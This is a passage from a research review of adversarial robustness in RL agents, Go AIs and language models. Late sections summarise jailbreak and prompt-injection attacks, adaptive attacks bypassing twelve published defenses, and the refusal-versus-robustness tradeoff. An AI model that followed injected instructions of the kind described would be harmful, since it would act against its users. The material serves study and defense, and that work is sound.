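Increasing the noise σ allows a larger B, but keeping the guarantee at 0.61 under the full Hopper budget would require σ = 7.9, and the agent would still have to succeed 90% of the time. The readings have a standard deviation of about 1, so that much noise would hide almost all the information the agent needs.

The same tradeoff applies to smaller amounts of noise. Suppose an agent succeeds in 99% of episodes at σ = 0.2 and in 90% at σ = 0.4.

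| Whole-episode budget B | Guarantee at σ = 0.2 | Guarantee at σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The noisier agent has the better guarantee only for budgets above about 0.42, and its nominal success is 9 percentage points lower. The noise reduces its chance of success in every episode, whether or not anyone attacks, because the agent can't turn it off without losing the certificate.

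Kumar and colleagues also add the noise during training, which can reduce the loss because the policy learns to act on noisy observations. Their CartPole and Mountain Car agents receive the last five observations instead of one. Averaging five independent noise draws cuts the noise by more than half, which helps if the quantity being measured changes slowly. The certificate still holds, because the proof covers policies that use past observations.

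### Proofs, attacks and comparisons between agents

A certificate can help show that one agent is more robust than another, which attacks alone can't do. Suppose agent A has a certified return of 150 and agent B has an attacked return of 120 under the same threat model. A's worst-case return is at least 150 and B's is at most 120, so A is more robust, even if the attack on B was weak. The Pong and CartPole results are comparisons of this kind, up to sampling error. If A's 150 were also an attacked return, a better attack on A could reverse the ranking.

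Certificates and attacks can also be used to check each other. If an attack within the stated budget pushes the average return below the certified value by more than sampling error, there is a mistake in the proof, the code or the estimate. The wrong constant in the example of the car and the ditch came to light this way. Testers who have a certificate should still run strong attacks, especially if engineers have changed the agent's noise, memory or filters since the certificate was computed.

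## Whether robustness carries over to other kinds of perturbation

A certificate or an attacked return applies to one threat model, but a robot in use may face several kinds of perturbation, such as an aging camera, a heavier load or a box left in its path. The table summarizes how agents trained against one kind of perturbation have coped with others. A dash marks a pairing that no experiment discussed here tested clearly.

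| Trained against | Same kind | Natural image changes | Perturbations correlated over time | Changed body or surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False observations | Depends on the method | Little protection, sometimes worse than vanilla | Mixed | Small gain, large loss of nominal return |
| Corrupted actions | Weaker than newer methods | – | Weaker than newer methods | Helps with mass and friction |
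| Forces on the body | Low returns under the worst adversary | – | – | Helps with mass and friction |

Benchmarks such as Robust Gymnasium could help fill the gaps.

### When a guarantee carries over

Suppose an agent earns at least 3,000 points under every attack in a set A. The same minimum holds for another set B if every attack in B has an equivalent in A, meaning one that leads this agent through the same states and rewards with the same probabilities.

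False observations do harm only through the actions they cause. Suppose no false observation within the attack budget changes a policy's motor command by more than 0.2. An attacker who can directly change the command by up to 0.2 can then cause anything the false observations could, so a guarantee against that attacker also covers false observations. A guarantee against false observations may not cover direct changes to the command, because false observations can only trigger commands that the policy gives for some observation within the budget.

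An action attacker can also imitate some changes in dynamics. In one form of action-robust training, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed in 2019, the environment receives the command

(1 − α)a + αā,

where a is the agent's command, ā is the adversary's, and both lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the command is the force on a cart without friction. If the cart's mass is k times normal, it accelerates as if the force were a/k. The adversary gets the same effect on a normal cart by choosing

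ā = a(1/k − 1 + α)/α.

With α = 0.1, this ā stays within its limits for any increase in mass up to 25%. With α = 0.2 the adversary can imitate increases up to 67%, and with α = 0.01 only up to 2%. A lighter cart is harder to imitate, because at full force it accelerates faster than a normal cart could under any permitted command. Mass changes in walking robots are harder still to imitate, because these robots have motors only at their joints and a heavier torso changes forces that no motor controls directly.

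The argument requires a guarantee against every attack in A. An agent that has only withstood the attacks it was tested on may still fail against B. It may also cope with perturbations that no attack in A can reproduce, but only a test can show that.

### Perturbations correlated over time

Most attackers in the earlier experiments could reverse every error from one step to the next. Real disturbances often change more slowly, as wind does. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore added a second limit to the usual budget. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

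‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ − pₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to ε/5. With Walker2d's usual budget of 0.05, the error in a reading can change by at most 0.01 per step, so the attacker needs ten steps to move it from −0.05 to 0.05. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the limit on change per step has no effect.

Every time-coupled attack also satisfies the ordinary ε limit, so the worst-case return under time-coupled attacks can't be lower than under independent ones. The time-coupled attacker has to remember its last perturbation, but memory gives it no advantage over the best independent attacker, who faces an ordinary MDP. An agent that withstood every independent perturbation would therefore withstand time-coupled ones too.

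Training against random noise does not protect an agent from errors that all push in the same direction, because random errors tend to cancel. Suppose each false reading pushes a robot 1 centimeter to the left or right. After 100 steps in random directions, the robot is typically about 10 centimeters off course. If all the errors point the same way, it is 1 meter off. An agent that trained only with random errors has rarely had to correct a drift that large.

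*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in tasks where a ball or car must earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low, for example by staying out of a hazardous area. The table gives the average safety cost under three attacks on observations. At each step, the maximum-cost attack picks the false observation with the highest expected future cost, without any coupling.

| Training | Attack in the test | Ball-Circle | Ball-Run | Car-Circle | Car-Run |
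|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Random noise | 1.16 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Random noise | Maximum cost | 65.30 | 141.37 | 40.70 | 58.58 |
| Random noise | Time-coupled | 72.80 | 140.37 | 38.42 | 34.52 |
| Maximum cost | Maximum cost | 8.58 | 4.58 | 2.74 | 0.44 |
| Maximum cost | Time-coupled | 25.32 | 29.32 | 2.80 | 0.36 |
| TCRL | Maximum cost | 15.56 | 6.62 | 7.58 | 0.72 |
| TCRL | Time-coupled | 3.84 | 1.56 | 2.38 | 0.18 |

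The agents trained on random noise failed about as badly under the maximum-cost attack as under the time-coupled one, so their main weakness was to deliberate attacks of either kind. The robustness gained by training against the maximum-cost attack carried over to the time-coupled attack on the two Car tasks, but on the Ball tasks the cost at least tripled. TCRL did best against the time-coupled attack, but under the maximum-cost attack it had a higher cost on all four tasks than the agents trained against that attack.

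TCRL uses a critic that estimates the worst future safety cost, much as WocaR-RL's critic estimates the worst return. It also adds two constraints that make the sequence of rewards harder for an attacker to exploit. Without the cost constraint based on this critic, the safety cost under the time-coupled attack rose from 3.84 to 17.54 on Ball-Circle and from 1.56 to 27.60 on Ball-Run. The critic is defined over all false observations within ε, whether or not the perturbations are coupled over time, so much of the protection seems to come from a defense against independent perturbations.

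The attack is a doubtful test of coupling. Xu and colleagues let ε̄ grow at every step by a fraction of the last perturbation's size. If it starts at 0.2ε and grows by a tenth of a full-size perturbation each time, it reaches 2ε after 18 steps, and the attack is an ordinary one from then on. The attacker was also supposed to lower reward and raise cost, with more weight on reward, but it would have met that objective better by leaving the observations unchanged. TCRL earned more reward under this attack than with no attack on all four tasks, including 900 points instead of 760 on Car-Run.

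Liang and colleagues propose a different defense, GRAD, which keeps a growing population of agents and adversaries. In each round, it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing adversaries and a new adversary against a mixture of the existing agents. It then adds both to the population and recomputes the mixtures. An agent trained this way can't simply forget how to handle earlier adversaries. Liang and colleagues prove that the process approaches an equilibrium in tasks of limited length with discrete actions, but the proof doesn't cover MuJoCo tasks, which have continuous actions.

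Under time-coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest older defense. In another test, each perturbation had to stay close to the average of the last ten. GRAD scored 2,869 points on Hopper, compared with 2,334 for PA-ATLA and 2,256 for WocaR-PPO, but on HalfCheetah it led WocaR-PPO by only 5%. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on these tasks, while the ATLA-type agents apparently trained for 2 million, which may explain part of its lead. The older defenses didn't collapse. PA-ATLA's score on Hopper was not far below the 2,521 that the original PA-ATLA agent scored under independent PA-AD attacks.

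The most useful result for testers is that WocaR-PPO did badly when ε̄ was 0.02 and better when the limit was looser. As with a larger ε, a looser limit can't weaken a perfect attacker, so the less restricted attackers must have missed attacks that the more restricted ones found. Liang and colleagues suggest that the restriction makes the search easier. If so, a tester who cares only about independent perturbations should still try time-coupled attackers.

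### Forces, motor commands and heavier robots

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained agents against an adversary that applies forces to the robot's body, then tested them with a different mass or friction than in training. RARL agents coped better than ordinary agents with changes in either property. When both changed together, RARL agents received significantly more reward for most combinations.

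If a torso gains mass Δm, it moves roughly as the original torso would under an extra downward force of Δm(g + a), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the torso's upward acceleration. For half a kilogram, that force is about 5 newtons at constant speed and 10 newtons when the torso accelerates upward at 10 meters per second squared. Training against an adversary that can push down on the torso this hard therefore gives the agent practice at carrying the extra mass.

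*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) tested action-robust training with SAC on MuJoCo and found a similar benefit. With α = 0.2, nominal return fell markedly on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but on most tasks the agents kept a larger share of their nominal return when the mass changed. With α = 0.01, they lost almost no nominal return and gained less protection. The cart example is consistent with this, since its adversary could imitate much larger increases in mass at α = 0.2. However, keeping a larger share doesn't guarantee a higher return. An agent that drops from 3,000 points to 2,100 keeps 70%, but it still earns less than one that drops from 5,000 to 2,500.

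To avoid choosing α by hand, Liu and colleagues adjust it during training according to how far the adversary's action is from the agent's. They tested their agents in 121 combinations of mass and friction per task. The agents did better than those trained with ordinary SAC or a fixed α on all four tasks, most clearly on Hopper and Walker2d, and their nominal return stayed close to ordinary SAC's on most tasks. One agent also kept 2,621 of its 3,043 points on Hopper under an attack on its observations. There is no result for ordinary SAC under the same attack, so this doesn't show that training on corrupted actions helped.

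Tests with stronger adversaries have been less favorable. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), one of four methods tested on HalfCheetah had a normalized return of 0.76 under random action noise but only 0.19 under the worst adversary. The best of the four reached 0.52 under that adversary. Liang and colleagues trained adversaries to corrupt the actions of agents that used Tessler's methods, among others. On Humanoid, their GRAD agents earned 17% more reward than these agents under independent attacks and 40% more under time-coupled ones. However, Liang and colleagues trained separate GRAD agents for attacks on observations, actions and both together, so these comparisons don't show that one agent can resist all three kinds of attack.

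They also changed the robots' physics, which is a real test of transfer. GRAD kept 96% of its return on Walker2d with a stiffer foot joint and 77% on Hopper with a stiffer leg joint, but only 23% on HalfCheetah with the back actuator's range bounded at 0.5. Agents trained specifically for uncertain dynamics did about as well on Walker2d and slightly worse on the other two. If commands can normally reach 1, an action attacker would need a budget of at least 0.5 to imitate the HalfCheetah bound.

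### Natural changes to Atari images

Agents trained against tiny pixel errors have done much worse when the whole picture changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered the images in simple ways that need no knowledge of the agent. The table shows the loss in score for agents trained with SA-DDQN (the SA penalty on a variant of DQN), with RADIAL and without a defense. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the score fell to the game's minimum.

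| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: vanilla | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
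| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The changes look minor. In BankHeist, the rotation is 1.4 degrees and the shift is one pixel in each direction. The vanilla agents collapsed too, so these results don't show that robust training makes agents worse. The one large difference favors the defense. In BankHeist, blur had almost no effect on the SA-DDQN agent's performance, while the vanilla agent lost nearly all of its performance.

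Korkmaz's claim that robust agents are worse comes from a second experiment, which varied the strength of each change. When every pixel was brightened by between 3.1 and 20 steps, the robust agents lost almost all their performance, while the vanilla agents lost a negligible amount. This is a serious practical weakness, because a camera's exposure can easily drift that far.

Even so, these changes all fall outside the protection the defenses promise, which covers errors of up to one brightness step out of 255. In BankHeist, the change in brightness and contrast multiplies each pixel's value by 1.2 and adds 40, so a value of 100 becomes 160, an error of 60 steps. Shifting the image by one pixel can cause an even larger error at the edge of a bright object. Sun and colleagues found SA-DQN and RADIAL agents much harder than vanilla agents to defeat with ordinary attacks on observations.

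The collapse at 3.1 steps is harder to explain. A budget of 3/255 allows an attack to brighten every pixel by 3 steps, and at that budget SA-DQN still scored 18.7 on Pong and 489 on BankHeist under the strongest attack tried. Either that attack missed a simple brightness change that does more damage, or the two tests used different agents or processed the images differently. Running the brightness test on the original agents would show which explanation is right.

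Korkmaz argues that adversarial training protects agents against fine-grained errors but leaves them more exposed to broad ones, such as a change in brightness. The blur result in BankHeist fits this explanation, because blur mainly removes fine detail. But compression artifacts also affect fine detail, and they ruined the same agent's performance.

Korkmaz also argues that ε measures visibility poorly. On a scale designed to match human perception, the change of perspective in Pong was 0.014 from the original image, while a standard adversarial attack was 0.613 away. The attack is sometimes closer to the original (in BankHeist, it was at 0.066 and blur was at 0.167), but a small ε clearly leaves out many changes that people would barely notice.

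*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, a 2024 workshop paper by Korkmaz, restates these results and adds black-box attacks from earlier work, in which perturbations were computed on vanilla agents and then shown to SA-DDQN agents. On the same scale from 0 to 1, perturbations computed on an agent trained on the same game caused damage of 0.40 on RoadRunner, 0.76 on BankHeist and 1.00 on Pong, while random noise caused at most 0.06.

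Korkmaz doesn't give the size of these perturbations, which matters most for Pong. Zhang and colleagues had certified every tested action of their Pong agent at 1/255, so no perturbation of that size could have changed its play in those episodes. The attack must have either used larger perturbations or targeted an agent without such a certificate. The results show that the agents are not robust to everything, which is a weaker claim than the title's.

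### Objects added to the surroundings

An attacker can also change the true state and let the agent see it correctly. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies this attack in Overcooked, a game in which one policy controls two cooks who make and serve soup. Before the game starts, the attacker makes at most three small changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. It uses the policy's gradients to find the changes that most weaken the agent's usual actions.

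The table gives average scores without and with the attack. The ordinary agents learned by playing with copies of themselves. "Varied starts" means training that starts from a mix of normal and altered kitchens. BAT, Wang and Liu's method, first teaches a trained agent to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the normal one, then continues reinforcement learning in both.

| Layout | Ordinary | RADIAL | Varied starts | BAT |
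|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 / 37 | 274 / 103 | 312 / 221 | 373 / 197 |
| Cross | 400 / 5 | 288 / 51 | 392 / 91 | 460 / 196 |
| Double Rings | 325 / 39 | 205 / 15 | 304 / 154 | 373 / 138 |
| Double Counters | 305 / 9 | 218 / 53 | 331 / 88 | 353 / 99 |
| Matrix | 321 / 11 | 202 / 15 | 331 / 106 | 336 / 108 |
| Clear Division | 550 / 5 | 304 / 25 | 540 / 114 | 612 / 248 |

RADIAL scored higher than ordinary training under attack on five of the six layouts, so some of its protection carried over. But it lost 20% to 45% of nominal return and still scored far below the agents trained in altered kitchens. RADIAL was trained against changes of at most 1/255 to each entry in the observation, while an added onion typically changes an entry from 0 to 1, which is 255 times as much.

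The extra objects rarely block the cooks, and Wang and Liu attribute the failures mainly to unfamiliar observations. Agents may therefore need examples of the changes they will meet more than a general method for robustness. Varied starts alone did better than BAT under attack on two layouts and about as well on Matrix. On most layouts, they lowered nominal return by less than 10% or raised it.

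## Whether the findings hold for large game-playing and language-model agents

The policies that Andam and colleagues tested in 2026 have two layers of 64 units, or about 5,700 weights for HalfCheetah. A Go network that researchers have attacked repeatedly has 46.6 million, and language models have billions. Attacks on small agents also used far more compute relative to the victim's training. Training one control policy took two to three hours, while attacking it took 1,382 CPU-hours. In Go, most attackers used between 5% and 26% of the compute used to train the victim.

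### Attacking KataGo by playing against it

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. The December 2023 version plays better than the best humans with only 64 visits per move.

The attacker here is KataGo's opponent. It can't falsify the board and may only play legal moves, so the threat model has no perturbation bound ε. The natural measure of the attack is the share of games the attacker wins. As in SA-RL, the victim stays fixed while the attacker learns by playing many games against it. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights or compute gradients through it.

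*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman search levels. The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole ring. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

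Such a weakness should be easy to fix in Go. Both players see the whole board, so an attacker can't hide information, and a perfect player would be as strong and as robust as possible. Unlike in some SA-MDPs, robustness therefore doesn't have to lower playing strength.

### New attackers against three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against three defended versions of KataGo.

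- **Seeded positions.** Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started a small share of its practice games from positions that contain the ring pattern. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- **Alternating training.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, much as ATLA does. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
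- **Vision transformer.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This tested whether convolution had caused the blind spot.

The compute shares in the table include the cost of the earlier attacker from which each new one started.

| Defense | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of KataGo's training compute |
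|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Alternating training | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
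| Alternating training | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Alternating training | New attacker, early start | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

Seeded positions worked well against the attackers they came from. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added to its training positions from the gift attack and from the ring attack on the December version. By May, the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor) to adapt an older ring attacker to the May network, which had taken about 41,500 GPU-days to train.

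Alternating training left KataGo vulnerable, though some of the results could have been mistaken for success. KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each attacker it trained with, and the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the networks they were trained to beat. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer than most, beat the networks from all nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weaker attackers had got stuck in training and that the networks they faced were no more robust than the final network.

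They also trained two attackers that had never seen the intermediate networks. These won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The attackers used 600 visits, but their wins at the lower setting did not depend entirely on looking further ahead than KataGo, since they still won at least 13% of games without any search.

*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that new attacks took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. That is true of the attacks that still work when KataGo searches a lot. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days in total, and the ninth-round attacker took 7,337. The gift attacker took only 1,865, but it does much worse when KataGo searches more.

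The vision transformer's attacker used more compute than its victim, mostly because the victim trained for only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the original attacker took another 409 GPU-days. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits even without being adapted, so convolution can't be the cause of the weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable to ring positions.

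Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developer began releasing in May 2024. There is less evidence on defenses in other games. Peng and colleagues report, from only a few experiments, that existing defenses did not stop their bystander attackers in StarCraft II and simulated driving.

### The cost in playing strength

Alternating training lowered KataGo's strength by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits. With that gap, the stronger player should win about 65% of games, and the undefended KataGo won 66% against the defended one. The defended version was still far stronger than any human, with an estimated rating of 5,017 compared with a human record of 3,877.

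Since a Go player doesn't have to give up strength to be robust, this loss must come from training. KataGo may have learned habits in its games against attackers that hurt it against normal opponents. Tseng and colleagues also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training to simplify their work, which could explain part of the loss.

The effect of seeded positions on KataGo's playing strength is unknown, because nobody trained an otherwise identical version without them. The May 2024 version was slightly stronger than the December version, but it had also trained for longer.

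The vision transformer needed 65,536 visits to reach about the strength that the December KataGo has with 64. Most of this gap probably comes from training, since KataGo had about 60 times as much. But when Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with the same settings as the transformer, it was slightly stronger than an eight-layer transformer with five times as many weights. The transformer architecture therefore seems to account for some of the gap.

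### Twelve language-model defenses

Language models face two common kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone else puts instructions into material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. Prompt injection is closer to the attacks on control agents, because in both the attacker corrupts what the agent observes.

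In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defenses against these attacks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attacks with little compute. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted the attack to each defense, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers.

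| Type of defense | Defense | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | Over 90% |
| Separate detector | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
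| Separate detector | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defense |

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents that use tools, succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the defenses Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark. Data Sentinel reported missing almost no attacks.

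The attackers used against RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel were trained by reinforcement learning, as SA-RL and PA-AD are. The results for MELON show most directly how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. The same kind of search succeeded against it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it.

These rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues tested different defenses on different benchmarks, mostly those from the original papers. They also set no tight limit on the attacker's compute, reasoning that a defense should hold against a well-funded attacker. The study therefore shows that the defenses can fail but, unlike the Go experiments, doesn't estimate how much compute an attack would need.

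Even these automated attacks missed weaknesses. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while each scenario was broken by at least one participant in a competition with more than 500 people.

### Training with attacks inside the loop

Nasr and colleagues also write that adversarial training on a fixed set of attacks fails against new ones, and that meaningful robustness has come only from optimizing the attacks inside the training loop. Even that robustness covers only the types of attack used in training. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, so for language models the claim is a prediction. The claim is also only about adversarial training and doesn't rule out other kinds of defense.

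*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (December 2025) gives the prediction some support. The researchers trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other, and the defender withstood three standard jailbreak attacks significantly better than the baselines did. But they ran those attacks with default settings instead of adapting them to the new model. The defender's advantage was also largest against attacks that write readable text, the kind the defense was mainly designed for. A newly trained attacker could succeed much more often, as happened with KataGo.

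KataGo's alternating training optimized attacks throughout, but it included only nine rounds of attackers. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as many as the 282 used to train KataGo against them. Tseng and colleagues think a way of producing many different attacks with less compute might eventually make KataGo robust, but nobody has shown that it would.

Some agents may be easier to protect by limiting what they can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that optimizes prompt injections against whatever defense an agent uses, including detectors trained on the benchmark's earlier attacks. The most robust defenses in its tests were CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the inputs to an agent's tools may come from.

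Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a message and send the summary to a colleague. A rule could require the recipient's address to come from the user's request or address book. The message might still fool the model, but the agent couldn't send the summary to an address found only in the message. Such a rule would presumably also block some legitimate tasks, such as replying to an address given in the message, so a fair test has to count them.

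*AutoDojo* reports single estimates without confidence intervals because even one run of the full evaluation was expensive, so its results can't reliably rank defenses with similar scores.

### Refusals and lost usefulness

A language model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, just as the coin-tossing policy can't be misled, so both would score well if only robustness were measured. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) separates refusal from robustness in tests of three Anthropic models. The tests appear to cover jailbreaks, so they don't measure how the models would handle prompt injection as agents.

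Attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1, so robustness improved with one release and then fell below its starting point with the next. The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 varied by type of attack and harm. The success rate of a single persuasive message rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while that of a search-based attack on child-safety requests fell by more than half.

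Part of the difference between the two Fable models came from how often they answered at all.

| Measure | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of matched adversarial prompts answered | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate of the search-based attack | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate after controlling for refusals | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Before the correction, the attack succeeded 74% more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. The correction reduced this difference to 25%, so Fable 5 was harder to attack partly because it refused more.

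These refusals don't measure lost usefulness, because the prompts were adversarial and refusing them may have been correct. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model turns down, so measuring it requires harmless requests. Nasr and colleagues did find that detectors wrongly flagged harmless data more often than the other defenses did. Many of the successful attacks didn't look obviously malicious, so a detector strict enough to catch them would flag significantly more harmless text.

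The low success rates are also weak evidence of progress since 2025, because the 2025 rates of over 90% came from attacks tuned to particular defenses, on other models and benchmarks. In the 2026 study, fixed attacks again understated vulnerability. 50,000 attempts to disguise harmful requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, far less often than the adaptive attacks.

### Text has no epsilon and no single return

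Defenses for large agents fail much as those for MuJoCo agents do. They hold against known attacks but lose to attackers trained or adapted later, and finding those attackers takes a lot of compute. But the measurements behind the control results are harder to apply to large agents.

An attack on HalfCheetah may change each reading by up to 0.15 standard deviations. No comparable limit works for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction's meaning, while a long added paragraph may change nothing. Penalties such as SA and certificates such as policy smoothing need a defined set of permitted perturbations, so they have no direct equivalent for attacks that may use any text. Testers can instead limit the attacker's compute, the number of attempts or the places where the attacker can insert text.

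An attacker who can try many times can usually defeat an agent even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 1%, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

Language agents also have no single return. A control agent's reward combines everything that matters in its task into one number, but a language agent needs separate scores for completed tasks, successful attacks and needless refusals. Suppose a defense lowers the share of tasks an agent completes from 80% to 70% and the success rate of injections from 40% to 10%. If a fraction p of tasks contain an injection, and each success does as much harm as h completed tasks do good, the average values per task are

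0.80 − 0.40ph without the defense

0.70 − 0.10ph with it.

Ignoring any effect of the injection on the task itself, the defense is worth using if ph is greater than 1/3. If 1% of tasks contain injections, a successful injection would have to do more harm than 33 completed tasks do good. Users with different values of h can reasonably prefer different agents, even if they agree on every measurement.

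The value of h is hard to estimate because a language agent's actions are open-ended. A HalfCheetah agent controls six joint forces, and a Go player either passes or chooses among at most 361 points. But an agent with access to email and files can delete records, reveal private data or do something that no tester thought to score. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, but attacks can fool that model too, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

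### Scale and the attacker's compute

Larger models might be more robust simply because they are more capable. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews evidence that more data and deeper or wider networks make image classifiers more robust, although researchers in that field concluded that scale alone isn't enough. The paper also warns against drawing conclusions from a few model sizes and a fixed amount of attack compute, since more compute for either the attacker or the defender could change the result.

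*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how the risk of a successful attack grows with the attacker's compute. It tests Qwen 2.5 language models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The results fit earlier findings that larger models aren't consistently more robust, while attackers predictably succeed more often as they use more compute.

A large model can look more robust when attacks are measured in compute rather than in number of attempts. Running a model with 7 billion weights takes roughly 14 times as much compute as running one with 0.5 billion. If the same number of attempts defeats both, attacking the larger one takes about 14 times as much compute. But training it on the same data also takes about 14 times as much, so the attacker's compute as a share of the developer's is the same for both models.

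The compute needed to defend a model may grow more slowly than the model itself. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) measured how much adversarial training it takes, in compute, to cut an attack's success rate to 10% without lowering ordinary accuracy by more than 2 points. The experiments used text classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. For classifying film reviews, the compute needed grew as model size raised to the power 0.35, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.54. At that rate, a model ten times as large needs about 2.2 times as much compute for its defense, which is a smaller share of the total.

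This favorable result holds for a defense trained and tested on the same type of attack. When the researchers trained on a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target. They also did not train a new attacker against the finished defense. Attackers trained that way defeated KataGo's defenses.

In Go, as Tseng and colleagues trained the vision transformer and the small convolutional network, both became stronger players but lost more often to the original attacker. More computation during play reduced losses, but only slowly against the strongest attacks. Raising the undefended KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits per move, more than 16,000 times as many as the attacker used, lowered the original attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%.
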